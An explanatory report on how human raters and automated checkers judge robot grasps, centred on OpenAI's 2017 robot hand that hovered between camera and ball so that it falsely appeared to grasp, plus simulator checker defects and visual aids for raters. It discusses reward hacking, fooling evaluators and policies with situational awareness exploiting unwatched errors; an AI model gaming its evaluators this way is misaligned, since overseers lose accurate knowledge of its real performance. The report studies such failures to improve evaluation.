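# Judging robot grasps with human feedback, and the limits of rewards learned from it

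## A robot that only appeared to grasp

In robot grasping, a mechanical hand has to take hold of an object and keep it. Engineers can program the movements directly or let the robot find them by trial and error, which requires a score for every try. One way to get the scores is to show people recordings of the robot, ask them which tries went better, and fit a computer model to their answers. The model then does most of the scoring. This approach is a form of learning from human feedback, which AI companies also use to train chatbots. It depends on people being able to tell from a recording whether the robot has the object.

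The best-known case in which human judges could not tell whether a robot was holding an object comes from *Learning from human preferences*, a blog post of 13 June 2017. In it, the AI company OpenAI presented a training method it had developed with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. OpenAI wanted a robot to grasp items, but the robot instead moved its gripping hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object when it held nothing. OpenAI then added thick white lines to the picture so that the judges could more easily estimate how far the hand and the object each were from the camera.

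### What the record contains

OpenAI's whole account of the case is three sentences and a short animation. The company does not report how many people judged the robot, how many judgments they made or how often they were wrong. It says it "addressed" the problem by adding white lines, but not how often the robot really grasped anything before or after the change. OpenAI presents the animation as an example of the false grasp, yet the lines meant to prevent that behaviour are already visible in it, and OpenAI does not explain why. The team may have replayed an old attempt with the lines drawn in, or the robot may have kept hovering for a while after raters could see them.

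The robot existed only in a simulator. OpenAI says it tested the method on simulated robotics and Atari video games. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article that reproduces the clip, describes a simulated robotic hand hovering near a yellow sphere on a platform, with a red sphere floating above. The missing numbers are more regrettable because a simulator stores the exact position of the hand and the ball at every moment, so real grasps would have been easy to count.

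The research paper behind the post, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), never mentions a grasping task, although it describes the method at length and has appendices on the experiments and the instructions to raters. The version presented at the NIPS machine learning conference that year does not mention one either. The robot experiments use eight standard simulated tasks, such as hopping, walking and keeping a pendulum upright. The closest to manipulation is a task in which an arm has to bring a green dot close to a red one, without taking hold of anything. DeepMind's own announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), came out a day before OpenAI's and also leaves out the case.

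Later writers credit the clip inconsistently. Krakovna and colleagues credit it to the paper. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, cites both the paper and the post. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) correctly cites only the post.

The story has also gained details in retelling. Dharna and colleagues write that people watched the robot from a single perspective and judged whether it was holding the object. The single viewpoint is a reasonable inference, since the robot could hardly have fooled people who saw it from several angles, but OpenAI does not state it. The yes-or-no judgment fits less well with the method in OpenAI's post, where people pick the better of two clips. The case is good evidence that this kind of failure can happen, but it doesn't show how common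 the failure is or how well white lines prevent it.

### How the training works

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The program learns a policy, the rule the robot uses to choose its movements based on what it senses. An attempt is one run of the task from start to finish, which the research papers call a rollout or an episode. Ordinarily, a programmer writes a formula that calculates the reward from what happens in an attempt. OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the formula with human judgments, in a loop of three steps.

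1. People judge clips. The robot begins by moving at random. The software cuts clips of one or two seconds from its attempts and shows them to a person in pairs, and the person picks the clip that comes closer to the goal. The person can also call a tie or answer "can't tell".
2. The software fits a reward model to the judgments. A reward model is a model that gives the robot's behaviour a score, and fitting it means adjusting it until the clips that people preferred tend to score higher than the clips they turned down. Christiano and colleagues use a neural network for this, with a formula that links scores to choices.
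3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the scores. It changes the policy so that later attempts earn more from the reward model.

The new policy produces new attempts, the software takes new clips from them, and the loop repeats. In practice the three steps run at the same time. According to OpenAI, the software mainly shows people the pairs where it is most uncertain which clip is better, because their judgments help most there. *Gathering human feedback*, OpenAI's announcement of a free software package called RL-Teacher, divides the system similarly into a web page for the human judges, a reward predictor (OpenAI's name for the reward model) and a learning agent.

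The middle step reduces how much a person has to review. A policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can watch all of it. Leike and colleagues estimate that a person has to review around 0.1 per cent. The reward model scores the other 99.9 per cent, and any mistake it has learned from the person's judgments affects those scores too.

No one in this loop checks whether the hand is holding the ball, so the report needs separate terms for succeeding and being judged to succeed. An attempt is an actual success if the physical outcome meets the stated definition of the task. It is a judged success if a human rater, or a model doing the rater's job, labels it a success. The method works because the two usually agree. When they disagree, the attempt is either a false success, which was judged successful but physically failed, or a missed success, which was judged a failure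 although the robot did the task. The hovering hand of 2017 was a false success. If OpenAI used paired clips for this task, as it did for the others, raters made the error by preferring clips in which the hand covered the ball to clips in which the hand was plainly somewhere else.

Training then built on that error. This is usually called exploitation, which means that training raises the score by using errors of the judge or the reward model instead of improving performance on the task. Ngo and colleagues, who cite the grasping robot, also call it reward hacking, while Krakovna and colleagues prefer the term specification gaming.

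More feedback can correct a reward model's error only if the raters can see the mistake. Leike and colleagues describe a policy for the video game Pong that, when people stopped giving feedback early in training, learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly without winning or losing a point. The reward model's predictions were too high for situations that nobody had judged. Anyone who watches such a rally can see that no one is scoring, so further judgments can correct the reward model. Leike and colleagues count this chance to spot and correct bad behaviour among the method's strengths. But raters who see more clips of the grasping robot from the same camera will approve of more hovering, which will reinforce the reward model's error. OpenAI's remedy addressed the raters' mistake by changing what they saw.

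### Why ask people at all

A reward formula would avoid the problem of misleading camera angles, but formulas for physical tasks easily go wrong. Krakovna and colleagues give an example from a task much like grasping, in which a simulated arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers who set the task rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, since that face is high up when the block sits on top of another. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which also raises the bottom face and is much easier than stacking. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better formula would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A person can see that the flipped block is not stacked without having these conditions spelled out.

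The main argument for human judgment is that people can often recognise success without being able to define it. Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which nobody knows how to build a suitable reward from a robot's sensor readings. A person could in principle demonstrate the task for the robot to copy, but this doesn't work when the robot's body is very unlike a human one.

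OpenAI's main demonstration was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged jumping robot. No standard reward for backflips existed, so a human evaluator compared about 900 pairs of clips, which took less than an hour. Meanwhile, the policy practiced for about 70 simulated hours, running much faster than real time. By the end, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and do it again.

For comparison, members of the team spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip themselves. Their formula multiplied the robot's backward rotation by one plus a weighted sum of its height, the effort of its joints and its backward movement, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. It worked too, though OpenAI found the result "a lot less elegant". The comparison covers only one behaviour and one formula, and OpenAI judged the elegance itself, so it is not a strong measurement. It does show that someone writing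 a reward by hand has to choose numbers that the idea of a backflip doesn't determine, such as counting joint effort a third as much as height.

The backflip's success also rests only on human judgment. Christiano and colleagues trained it on their own judgments, though they used hired contractors for most of their other robot tasks, and their evidence for the result is a set of videos. Few people would doubt that it worked, because viewers can see everything that defines a backflip as the robot leaves the ground, turns over and lands on its foot. A grasp depends on contact between the fingers and the object, which the hand can easily block from view. OpenAI calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Grasping is also challenging to specify, but with a single camera it can be hard to judge. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledges that its algorithm is "only as good as the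 human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct".

### Tricking the raters without meaning to

OpenAI describes the hovering robot as an example of policies that "trick the evaluators", and Krakovna and colleagues write that it learned to fool them. Both phrases suggest a plan, but the training loop can produce the same result without one.

OpenAI has published no record of the run, but it probably went as follows. Early on, the hand moved at random and sometimes drifted in front of the ball. Raters preferred those clips because the hand seemed to be on the ball. The reward model learned to give such positions a high score, and the reinforcement learning algorithm made the movements that led to them more frequent. After enough rounds, the hand went to that spot every time. A real grasp would also have scored well, but it requires the fingers to close in the right place at the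 right moment, which random movement rarely achieves, whereas there are many ways for the hand to end up between the camera and the ball. The policy needed no information about cameras or raters, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well.

Dharna and colleagues make the same point about programs that played the dungeon game NetHack and collected points in the early levels instead of advancing. They write that the programs did not know anyone objected and were only maximising the feedback they received. Ngo and colleagues also attribute the mistake to the human supervisors, who "mistakenly" gave the grasping policy a high reward.

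Whether to call this deception depends on the definition. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others, as a means to some outcome other than the truth. Their definition explicitly does not require an AI system to have beliefs or goals. It requires a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to mislead people and that results from optimising for something other than the truth. The hovering hand fits this definition because it regularly led raters to believe that the robot had the ball, and the robot learned the behaviour through training that raised a score.

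The definition suits Park and colleagues, who care more about reducing harm than about what goes on inside the machine. But it puts a policy that has stumbled on a blind spot in the same class as one that predicts what its judges will notice. Ngo and colleagues distinguish the two, using the term situational awareness for a policy's ability to apply knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including how its human supervisors will react. A policy with enough situational awareness could behave well most of the time and exploit errors only where it predicts that no one will catch them. The 2017 case doesn't require that explanation. A policy that has merely learned to put its hand in a certain place will do so whether or not anyone is watching, and a view from the side would show that it isn't grasping the object.

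## What counts as a successful grasp, and how to measure it

The hovering hand of 2017 held nothing, so it fails under any definition of a grasp. But if a robot closes its fingers on an object, lifts it and drops it a second later, two people who watch the same recording can reasonably disagree about whether it grasped the object. The terms "false success" and "missed success" also have no fixed meaning until a grasp is defined, so anyone who wants to collect judgments needs to write a definition first.

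### One attempt under eight criteria

Suppose a robot with a two-finger gripper has to move a wooden spoon from a table into a shallow tray beside it. The fingertips touch the handle and close until the handle stops them. The arm raises the spoon 10 centimetres, holds it still for two seconds, then starts to swing towards the tray. The spoon slips out 0.4 seconds later, lands on the rim of the tray and slides in. The table shows how this attempt scores under eight possible criteria.

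| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The fingers touch the object | Success | Both fingertips reached the handle |
| The gripper closes on the object | Success | The handle stopped the fingers before they met |
| The object leaves the surface | Success | The spoon rose 10 cm |
| The object stays up for two seconds | Success | It fell after 2.4 seconds |
| The object stays up for three seconds | Failure | It fell after 2.4 seconds |
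| The object stays in the gripper under shaking | Failure | The start of a swing was enough to dislodge it |
| The robot carries the object to the target and releases it there | Failure | The gripper never opened |
| The object ends up in the target | Success | The spoon slid into the tray |

Touching an object and closing the gripper on it are weak criteria because a robot can do both without being able to lift the object. It may only push a spoon along the table, for example. Most researchers therefore require a lift. Platt's review of the field, *Grasp Learning* (2022), describes the basic measure as the proportion of attempts in which the robot grasps an object and lifts it above a threshold height. The threshold matters because a gripper can tilt one end of an object upwards while the other still rests on the table.

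Requiring the robot to hold an object for a set time catches grasps that fail slowly. In *The Feeling of Success*, by Calandra, Owens and colleagues (2017), the robot lifted each object and waited two seconds, so that a badly held object had time to slip. In *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability*, by Nakahara, Buvailik and colleagues (2026), the robot had to lift the object 100 millimetres and go three seconds without dropping it. The spoon would count as a success in the 2017 data but a failure in the 2026 data.

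The right criterion depends on what the robot is for. In *Robot Learning of Shifting Objects for Grasping in Cluttered Environments*, Berscheid, Meißner and Kröger (2019) wanted a robot to empty industrial bins, so they rewarded it only if it both grasped an object and deposited it in a second bin. Checking only where the object ends up is riskier, because the robot then gets credit if the object falls there by luck.

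The same ambiguity turned up in *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), one of the largest grasping experiments. *QT-Opt* trained a policy on more than 580,000 real grasp attempts by seven robot arms and let the policy decide when to end each attempt. Kalashnikov and colleagues define success as holding an object above a certain height at the end of the attempt. In some tests, the robot lifted a soft toy octopus by a tentacle and the policy ended the attempt, but the octopus slipped out as the arm continued to rise. This seems to meet the written definition of success, but the software recorded a failure because it checked for the object later. Kalashnikov and colleagues note that they could have ended attempts at a greater height to get more reliable feedback.

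Success rates from different laboratories are hard to compare, even when the laboratories define success the same way. Platt gives three reasons: teams test on different objects, some combine several camera views while others use one, and the robots differ. In his table of methods for grasping from any direction, one of the older methods has the highest success rate for cluttered piles, 93 per cent, although more than half of the other methods outperformed it in direct comparisons. Comparison is even harder when definitions also differ, as when one laboratory requires a two-second hold and another requires three seconds.

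### What the instruments measure

Even a clear definition of a successful grasp has to be turned into a measurement, and each instrument measures something slightly different from whether the robot is holding the object.

**Gripper width.** The position of the gripper's motor shows how far apart the fingers are after closing. If they stopped before meeting, something is probably between them. A sheet of paper holds the fingers apart so little that the gripper looks empty, resulting in a missed success. The edge of a bin can also stop the fingers, resulting in a false success. The width alone doesn't show whether the object has left the table.

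**Gripper force.** A gripper can also measure how hard its fingers press. An empty gripper also registers a force when its fingertips squeeze together, so the reading is more useful combined with the width. Berscheid and colleagues took the force reading only after the robot had lifted the object and moved it to a random position above the second bin, by which time many poor grasps would have failed. Measuring success this way let them train on about 25,000 grasps in around 100 hours with little human involvement. They would have needed a second, independent measurement of the same grasps to find out how often the force reading was wrong.

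**Touch sensors.** Calandra and colleagues fitted each finger with a GelSight sensor, a soft gel pad with a small camera behind it that films how the gel deforms against an object. To label their attempts, they trained a neural network to recognise contact in gel images taken two seconds after the lift, and labelled borderline cases by hand. The sensor covers only 24 by 18 millimetres, so it can miss contact elsewhere on the finger. The gel also tears and needs replacing, and a new pad produces slightly different images.

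**Images taken before and after the drop.** Kalashnikov and colleagues judged each grasp by comparing two photographs of the bin, without looking at the gripper. After each attempt, the arm moves out of the camera's view and the camera photographs the bin. The robot then tries to drop whatever it is holding into the bin, and the camera takes a second photograph. If the gripper was empty, the two photographs should be almost identical, so the software records a success only if the difference between them exceeds a threshold.

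A hand hovering in front of an object would fail this test, because nothing would fall into the bin. But the software can miss small objects, because they change few pixels. Kalashnikov and colleagues examined 28 recorded failures of their best policy and found that 3 were successful grasps. In their main evaluation, seven robots made 102 attempts each, and 28 failures out of 714 would match the reported success rate of 96 per cent. If those are the same 28, correcting the three errors raises the rate only from 96.1 to 96.5 per cent.

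That check covered only the recorded failures, so it gives no estimate of false successes. These could occur if, for example, an object already in the bin rolled over between the two photographs. The test also doesn't identify which object the robot picked up. This didn't matter for Kalashnikov and colleagues, who rewarded the robot for picking up any object, but it would matter if the robot had to fetch a particular one.

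**The object's height.** Nakahara and colleagues used a camera and an image-recognition model to locate the object after the lift and measure its height. When the model couldn't find the object, for instance because something blocked the view, the software used the fingertip positions instead. The researchers also corrected some labels by eye. Automatic labelling from a camera, like human rating, is therefore harder when the hand hides the object.

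**Distance between hand and object.** A short distance is easy to calculate and usually accompanies a grasp, but it is only a proxy for one. In *Deep intrinsically motivated continuous actor-critic for efficient robotic visuomotor skill learning*, Hafez, Weber and colleagues (2019) counted a simulated grasp as successful if the centre of the hand was within 4 centimetres of the centre of the object. On its own, this rule would accept a hand hovering beside the object. They made the test much stronger by turning the robot's shoulder back 20 degrees before measuring. An object still close to the hand after the turn has probably moved with it, although the hand may have dragged it along the table.

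Hafez and colleagues used a weaker proxy on their physical robot, a child-sized humanoid called NICO. The robot put the object down at a random place and recorded the angle of its shoulder. It then had to find the object again from a camera image, and a grasp counted as successful if the shoulder came within 1.7 degrees of the recorded angle. They report 19 successes in 25 trials. This test checks whether the arm reached the right place, but not whether the fingers then closed around the object.

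### How much touch adds to vision

Calandra and colleagues tested how well different sensors can predict the outcome of a grasp. They recorded 9,269 attempts on 106 objects, with grip forces ranging from firm to too gentle. Neural networks used sensor data from just after the fingers closed, before the lift, to predict whether the object would still be in the gripper two seconds after the lift. The researchers tested the networks on objects left out of the training data.

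Predictions from ordinary camera images were correct 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent for chance. A depth camera, which measures distances, reached 73.2 per cent, and touch alone reached 75.6 per cent. Camera and touch together did best, at 77.8 per cent. The camera showed where the gripper was on the object, but little about how firm the grip was.

Nakahara and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer equipment, using a four-fingered hand and a network that analysed three seconds of video instead of still images. They made 10,000 attempts with 200 objects. Adding touch raised accuracy from 79.56 to 83.55 per cent. About 53 per cent of the attempts failed, so a network that always predicted failure would have had that accuracy.

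Touch added nine percentage points in 2017 and four in 2026. Better video analysis may explain part of the difference, but the hands, objects and labels also changed. In 2017 the labels came mostly from the touch sensors, which may have favoured predictions based on touch, since a worn gel pad could affect both the prediction and the label. In 2026 most labels came from a camera and touch still helped, so the newer result is more convincing evidence that touch provides information the camera lacks, even though the gain is smaller.

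Knowing where and how an object presses on the fingertip is much more informative than knowing only that they are in contact. When Nakahara and colleagues reduced each touch image to a single average colour, the advantage over a network without touch disappeared. Images of only 28 by 28 pixels restored most of that advantage. Pressure readings, sound and fingertip acceleration each gave almost no benefit when used as the only touch signal.

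They also used the predictions on the robot. It lifted an object only if the network predicted that the grasp would probably hold, and otherwise let go and tried again. With touch sensing, the success rate among lifts was 10.5 percentage points higher than without it. That figure leaves out grasps the robot abandoned before lifting, so it isn't comparable with a success rate per attempt.

Touch matters less if the robot already has the object's exact position. In a simulation described in *The Role of Tactile Sensing for Learning Reach and Grasp* (2025), policies received the object's exact position and type, and those with touch information succeeded about as often as those without. The experiment tested learning to grasp rather than judging whether a grasp succeeded, and no real camera provides exact positions. Still, the result fits the explanation that touch helps by supplying information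 the camera can't.

None of these numbers measures how well people judge a finished grasp. Someone who watches the whole lift has far more evidence than a network that has to predict the outcome. But if the recording stops when the fingers close, a rater has roughly the same evidence as the 2017 camera network, which beat chance by only seven points.

### Errors in simulated success checks

In a simulator, a program can look up the exact position of every object, but it is harder to decide from those positions whether an attempt succeeded. Most simulated benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing policies, use a success checker, a short hand-written program that labels each attempt a success or a failure. Developers often test a checker on a scripted demonstration that does the task as intended. This test doesn't show how the checker will label attempts by a learned policy,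 which may stop halfway or finish the task in another way.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the checkers of 142 tasks in three benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. They gave a large language model each task's instructions and checker code. The model proposed four situations per task in which the checker might be wrong and wrote programs to create them in the simulator. The checker gave the verdict the model had predicted in 183 of the 568 situations. A second AI model then checked images of each scene from several angles, without seeing the code, and rejected about two thirds of the cases, many because the situation could arise only if the program artificially moved an object into place.

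Song and colleagues found 61 defects in 49 tasks, after removing duplicates. Forty produced false successes, which the team calls phantom successes, and 21 produced missed successes, which it calls silent failures. Two human annotators confirmed all 61. The true number is probably higher, because the search stopped at four ideas per task.

One of the tasks is to place an object on a stand. The checker required the object to be within 3 centimetres of the stand horizontally and the robot's grippers to have received the command to open. It didn't check the object's height or whether the object touched the stand. The audit program made the robot pick up a computer mouse, hold it above the stand and send the command to open. One simulation step later, the checker reported success and the attempt ended, with the mouse still in the gripper 21 centimetres above the stand. The test was staged, so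 it doesn't show that any trained policy behaves this way.

The command to open is a proxy for letting go, and it can wrongly indicate either success or failure. In another task, a cup stood on its coaster and the arm had already moved away, but the checker reported failure because the opening command was 0.7 and the checker required more than 0.8. Proxies like this caused 16 of the 61 defects. Another 17 checkers left out a condition in the instructions, such as shaking the bottle in a task called "shake bottle". Fifteen added a condition that the instructions didn't include. One RoboDojo checker rejected a figure 8 that was upside down, although an 8 looks the same either way up. The rest accepted positions that were too far off, or results that lasted only a moment.

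Song and colleagues repaired the checkers in three steps.

1. Measure the physical state. The repaired checker treats an object as held while the gripper exerts force on it and as released when that force is gone. It rejects the hovering mouse because the fingers are still pressing on it.
2. Match the conditions to the instructions. The repair adds whatever the instructions require and the checker ignored, and removes whatever the checker required and the instructions don't mention.
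3. Require the result to last. The conditions have to hold for one second. An original checker had accepted a stack of three blocks that began to fall within 60 milliseconds.

They then scored the same attempts by trained policies with the old and the new checkers. The largest share of verdicts changed, 9.1 per cent, was for a policy called VPP on RoboDojo. All of these were successes that the old checkers had missed, so the repair raised VPP's measured success rate from 30.0 to 39.1 per cent. That test covered only 11 tasks, all with defects the audit had already found, so the figure overstates the effect on the whole benchmark. On all 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, the largest share of changed verdicts was 5.6 per cent. The ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

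Averages of this size hide large errors in single tasks. In a task that required pressing a bell, the X-VLA policy's success rate fell from 95 to 20 per cent after the repair, and another policy's fell to zero. Their grippers had stopped above the bell without touching it. The original checker counted these attempts as successes because the simulator reported contact across an air gap of up to 2 centimetres. The error resembles the hovering hand of 2017, though it came from the code rather than the camera angle.

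How much such errors matter depends on how the verdicts are used. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, argues that errors tend to average out when a score is used only to rank existing attempts. But training searches for behaviour that scores well, so even a rare error can make the score useless as a reward.

### A definition that raters and instruments can share

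The following definition suits a robot whose task is to pick up one particular object.

A grasp is successful if the robot lifts the named object at least 10 centimetres above the surface where it lay and then holds it at or above that height for three continuous seconds, while the object touches nothing except the robot's hand. Any other outcome is a failure.

The height and the holding time come from Nakahara and colleagues. Other values could be just as reasonable, as long as everyone uses the same ones. The last condition excludes an object that leans on the wall of a bin or hangs from another object. The definition leaves out where the fingers go and which way up the object is, since neither is part of the instruction to pick it up. The spoon fails because it fell after 2.4 seconds, even though it landed in the tray.

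| Condition | What a rater looks for | What an instrument measures |
|---|---|---|
| The named object | It matches the picture in the instructions | Object recognition, or only one object within reach |
| 10 cm above the surface | The lowest point of the object is above a 10 cm mark | Height of the object from a depth camera or the simulator |
| Only the hand touches it | Free space around the object, with the fingers on it | Touch or force at the fingers, and no contact elsewhere |
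| Three seconds | A clock in the recording | The same readings throughout the three seconds |

If the task includes putting the object down, the definition must also require that the object rest on the target for one second while the hand exerts no force on it.

The recording has to be long enough to show all of this. The clips that raters compared in 2017 were too short to contain a three-second hold. The recording also has to show the space under the object and where the fingers touch it, which a single camera often doesn't. A rater who can't see one of the conditions should answer "can't tell", and the grasp should be judged from instrument readings instead.

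## What human raters can see, and which visual aids help

A camera image doesn't record how far each object is from the lens. People usually infer distance without noticing, because they know roughly how big things are and can see which ones overlap. These cues can mislead them when they judge a robot's grasp, because the hand overlaps the object in the image whether it is holding the object or hovering well in front of it.

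### How a 15-centimetre gap disappears

An object's width in a picture, in pixels, is its real width times the camera's focal length in pixels, divided by its distance from the camera. Suppose the focal length is 600 pixels, which is realistic for a webcam with a picture 640 pixels wide. A 5 cm cube 1.00 m away is then 600 × 0.05 ÷ 1.00 = 30 pixels wide. If a gripper is 15 cm nearer the camera with its fingers 6 cm apart, the gap between them is 600 × 0.06 ÷ 0.85 = 42 pixels wide. If the gripper is also on the line from the camera to the cube, the cube appears to be between the fingers, even though it is 15 cm behind them.

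At the cube's distance, the same fingers would be 36 pixels apart. The 15 cm error therefore adds only 6 pixels, which help a rater only if she knows how far the gripper is open. Fingers 5.1 cm apart at 0.85 m span the same 36 pixels as fingers 6 cm apart around the cube. The closer fingers would look slightly thicker (14 pixels instead of 12 for a finger 2 cm wide), but a rater could easily miss this in a moving clip.

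Researchers call this partial observability because the judge sees only part of the world's state, so different outcomes can produce the same picture. A look-alike failure is a failed attempt that resembles a success in the recording. The resemblance depends on the view. A second camera at right angles to the first, also 1 m from the cube, shows the 15 cm gap as 90 pixels, three times the width of the cube.

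The table shows the same calculation for smaller gaps. The stereo pair is two cameras side by side, about as far apart as human eyes.

| View | Trace of the gap | 15 cm gap | 1 cm gap | 1 mm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera, 1 m away | Fingers look too far apart | 6 pixels | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Stereo pair, 6 cm apart, 1 m away | Hand and cube shift by different amounts between the two pictures | 6 pixels | 0.4 | 0.04 |
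| Side camera, 1 m away | Empty space between hand and cube | 90 pixels | 6 | 0.6 |
| Side camera, 20 cm away | Empty space between hand and cube | 450 pixels | 30 | 3 |

The first two rows match because the gripper opening and the spacing of the stereo cameras are both 6 cm. The stereo pair is still more useful, since its shift doesn't depend on how far the gripper is open. Only the nearest camera shows a 1 mm gap as more than one pixel, but its view is just 21 cm wide.

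### The right depth and an empty hand

Suppose the gripper is at the correct depth, with one finger on each side of the cube. If the fingers are 6 cm apart, there is a 5 mm gap on each side, or 3 pixels in the front camera's picture. If they close to 5.2 cm, the gap on each side is 1 mm, which is less than a pixel. The robot still isn't holding the cube, and an aid that shows only depth can't reveal this. Even fingers that touch the cube may press too lightly to lift it.

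Research on teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, treats the two kinds of information separately. Lin, Krishnan and Li, in *Comparison of Haptic and Augmented Reality Visual Cues for Assisting Tele-manipulation*, gave operators cues for where the target is, when the robot is near a limit, whether the object is in a position to be grasped, and whether the grasp has succeeded. They built visual versions, drawn over the operator's view, and haptic versions, which the operator feels. A cue for the target's location can help the operator bring the hand to the right place, but the operator needs a different cue to know that the hand is holding something.

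People can mark the moment of visible contact quite consistently. For *RoboInF* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully robots follow instructions, one annotator marked by eye the frames in which contact occurred, then did so again for 16 recordings at least a day later without seeing the first marks. Across 24 matched contacts, the two sets differed by 0.052 seconds on average, or between one and two frames of ordinary video. This shows that the marks were repeatable but not that they were correct, because an annotator who always mistook a near miss for a touch would repeat that mistake just as precisely.

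A rater usually has to infer contact from its effects, such as a soft object denting or a loose one shifting when a finger pushes it. The lift gives the best evidence. If an object rises with the hand and stays up with clear space beneath it, the hand must be supporting it, even if the rater can't see the fingertips.

### Lines and shadows

A visual aid is anything added to the rater's view to show depth or contact. The white lines of 2017 are one example, though OpenAI doesn't explain how raters were supposed to use them. A line can show depth if it is drawn straight down from the gripper to the table. If the camera in the worked example points horizontally from 30 cm above the table, the hovering gripper is about 7 cm above the table. Its line meets the table 15 cm in front of the cube. In the picture, that spot is 32 pixels below the point under the cube's centre, so a rater can see at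 once that the gripper is in front of the cube.

A simulator can easily draw a line from the hand down to the table because it already has the position of every object. On a real robot, the software needs the positions of the camera, hand and table, and an error in any of them puts the line in the wrong place. A grid printed on the table is easier to provide, but it shows only where things stand on the table, so raters still need the line to place a hovering hand. Neither the line nor the grid shows whether the fingers touch the object.

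*Exploring the Visual Space to Improve Depth Perception in Robot Teleoperation* describes an experiment with similar aids. It used augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a person's view of the real scene, to help operators position a gripper above an object before grasping it. One design added a virtual circle, another added virtual extensions to the gripper's fingers, and a third matched coloured virtual circles to a real colour map. The researchers varied the operator's distance from the workspace and the object's position, and measured the time taken, the success of the grasp and how certain the operators felt.

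Raters' certainty should be measured separately from their accuracy, because an aid could make people more confident without making them more accurate. Preferences should be treated with the same caution. Krishnan, Lin and Li (2023), in *Human Preferred Augmented Reality Visual Cues for Remote Robot Manipulation Assistance*, asked 18 people which overlays they liked when controlling a robot with various levels of autonomy. The answers can help to design a screen that people are willing to use, but the overlay they like best may not be the one that prevents the most errors.

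Shadows give similar information to a drop line. If the lamp is directly overhead, the gripper's shadow falls where the foot of the line would be, and when an object leaves the table, its shadow separates from it. Viewers rely heavily on shadows. *Perception of scene layout from optical contact, shadows, and motion* summarises a 1997 experiment by Kersten and colleagues in which observers watched a ball move diagonally across a box and judged its height. The path of the shadow determined how they saw the ball move, even when changes in the ball's size on the screen conflicted with it. In the gripper example, the only depth cue in the front view was a small change in size, so a clear shadow would probably outweigh it.

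A shadow helps raters judge depth if it is accurate. Kersten describes a demonstration in which a square stays still while its shadow moves, and viewers see the square move in depth. The Kersten Lab also shows a version for both eyes, in which the stereo information indicates the opposite movement. Viewers at first see the movement the shadow suggests, and the stereo information seems to override it only after a while. A rater may not see that change in a clip of one or two seconds. Mamassian, Knill and Kersten, in *The perception of cast shadows*, conclude that shadows matter most for judging how objects are arranged in space, especially when the shadow moves, although a moving shadow can be interpreted in several ways.

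Robot recordings therefore need controlled lighting, because a low lamp throws the shadow sideways and several lamps produce several shadows. The hand's shadow can also merge with the object's just when the rater needs to tell them apart. A simulator can use a single virtual lamp overhead, while a laboratory may have to cover its windows. These experiments apply to raters better than most perception research does, since the observers, like raters, passively watched images on a screen. But the observers were judging the path of a simple shape, and a shadow can show that an object has left the table but not what is holding it up.

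### More cameras

A second fixed camera is the most direct remedy for hidden depth. In one picture, a gripper anywhere along the camera's line of sight to the cube can appear to be around it. If the gripper also appears around the cube from a second direction, it must be where the two lines of sight cross, which is at the cube. The cameras don't need to be at right angles. A second camera 1 m from the cube and at 30 degrees to the first would still show the 15 cm gap as about 52 pixels.

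The second camera can have its own blind spot. In the worked example, the front camera shows the fingers to the left and right of the cube, so from the side the nearer finger covers part of the cube. The best view for judging depth may therefore show contact poorly. *Generating Future Observations to Estimate Grasp Success in Cluttered Environments* (2024) describes a neural network that estimated the success of a grasp from a picture of the gripper about to close. It reached 89.7 per cent accuracy, which the researchers treat as an upper bound, after they removed cases in which the gripper largely hid the object. They identified these cases by a wrist angle within about 43 degrees of zero. A team collecting human judgments can't discard such attempts so easily, because a policy may learn to use those wrist angles.

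Extra views also require more attention. *Perception and Action Augmentation for Teleoperation Assistance in Freeform Telemanipulation* lists additional camera angles as a way to give operators more information, but warns that teleoperation interfaces can be complicated to use. Raters have a smaller version of this problem because they don't control a robot, but they must still check that two pictures show the same moment and decide which to believe when the pictures seem to conflict.

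A wrist camera moves with the hand, so when the arm rises, a gripped object stays nearly still in the picture while the table recedes, whereas an object left behind shrinks. An object that stays nearly still during the lift is strong evidence of a grasp, and a hand hovering in front of an object couldn't easily imitate this. But a large object can fill the whole picture, and the wrist view gives little idea of how high the object is or whether it leans on something, so a wrist camera works best alongside a fixed one.

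Many existing recordings don't offer this choice. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) assembled 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources to test AI judges. Most sources supply video from one fixed outside camera. Two supply three synchronised views including a wrist camera, two supply an outside and a wrist view, and two provide only a picture from the start and another from the end.

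Stereo recordings give each eye its own picture, as in natural vision. In *Visual Cues for Perceiving Distances from Objects to Surfaces*, Hu, Creem and colleagues (2002) tested stereo vision in virtual reality, along with shadows and interreflections (the faint light that two nearby surfaces throw on each other). Participants did simple tasks that depended on judging the distance between a fixed surface and an approaching object. Only stereo had a statistically significant effect on performance in the first experiment, but all three cues did in the second, which used a different method.

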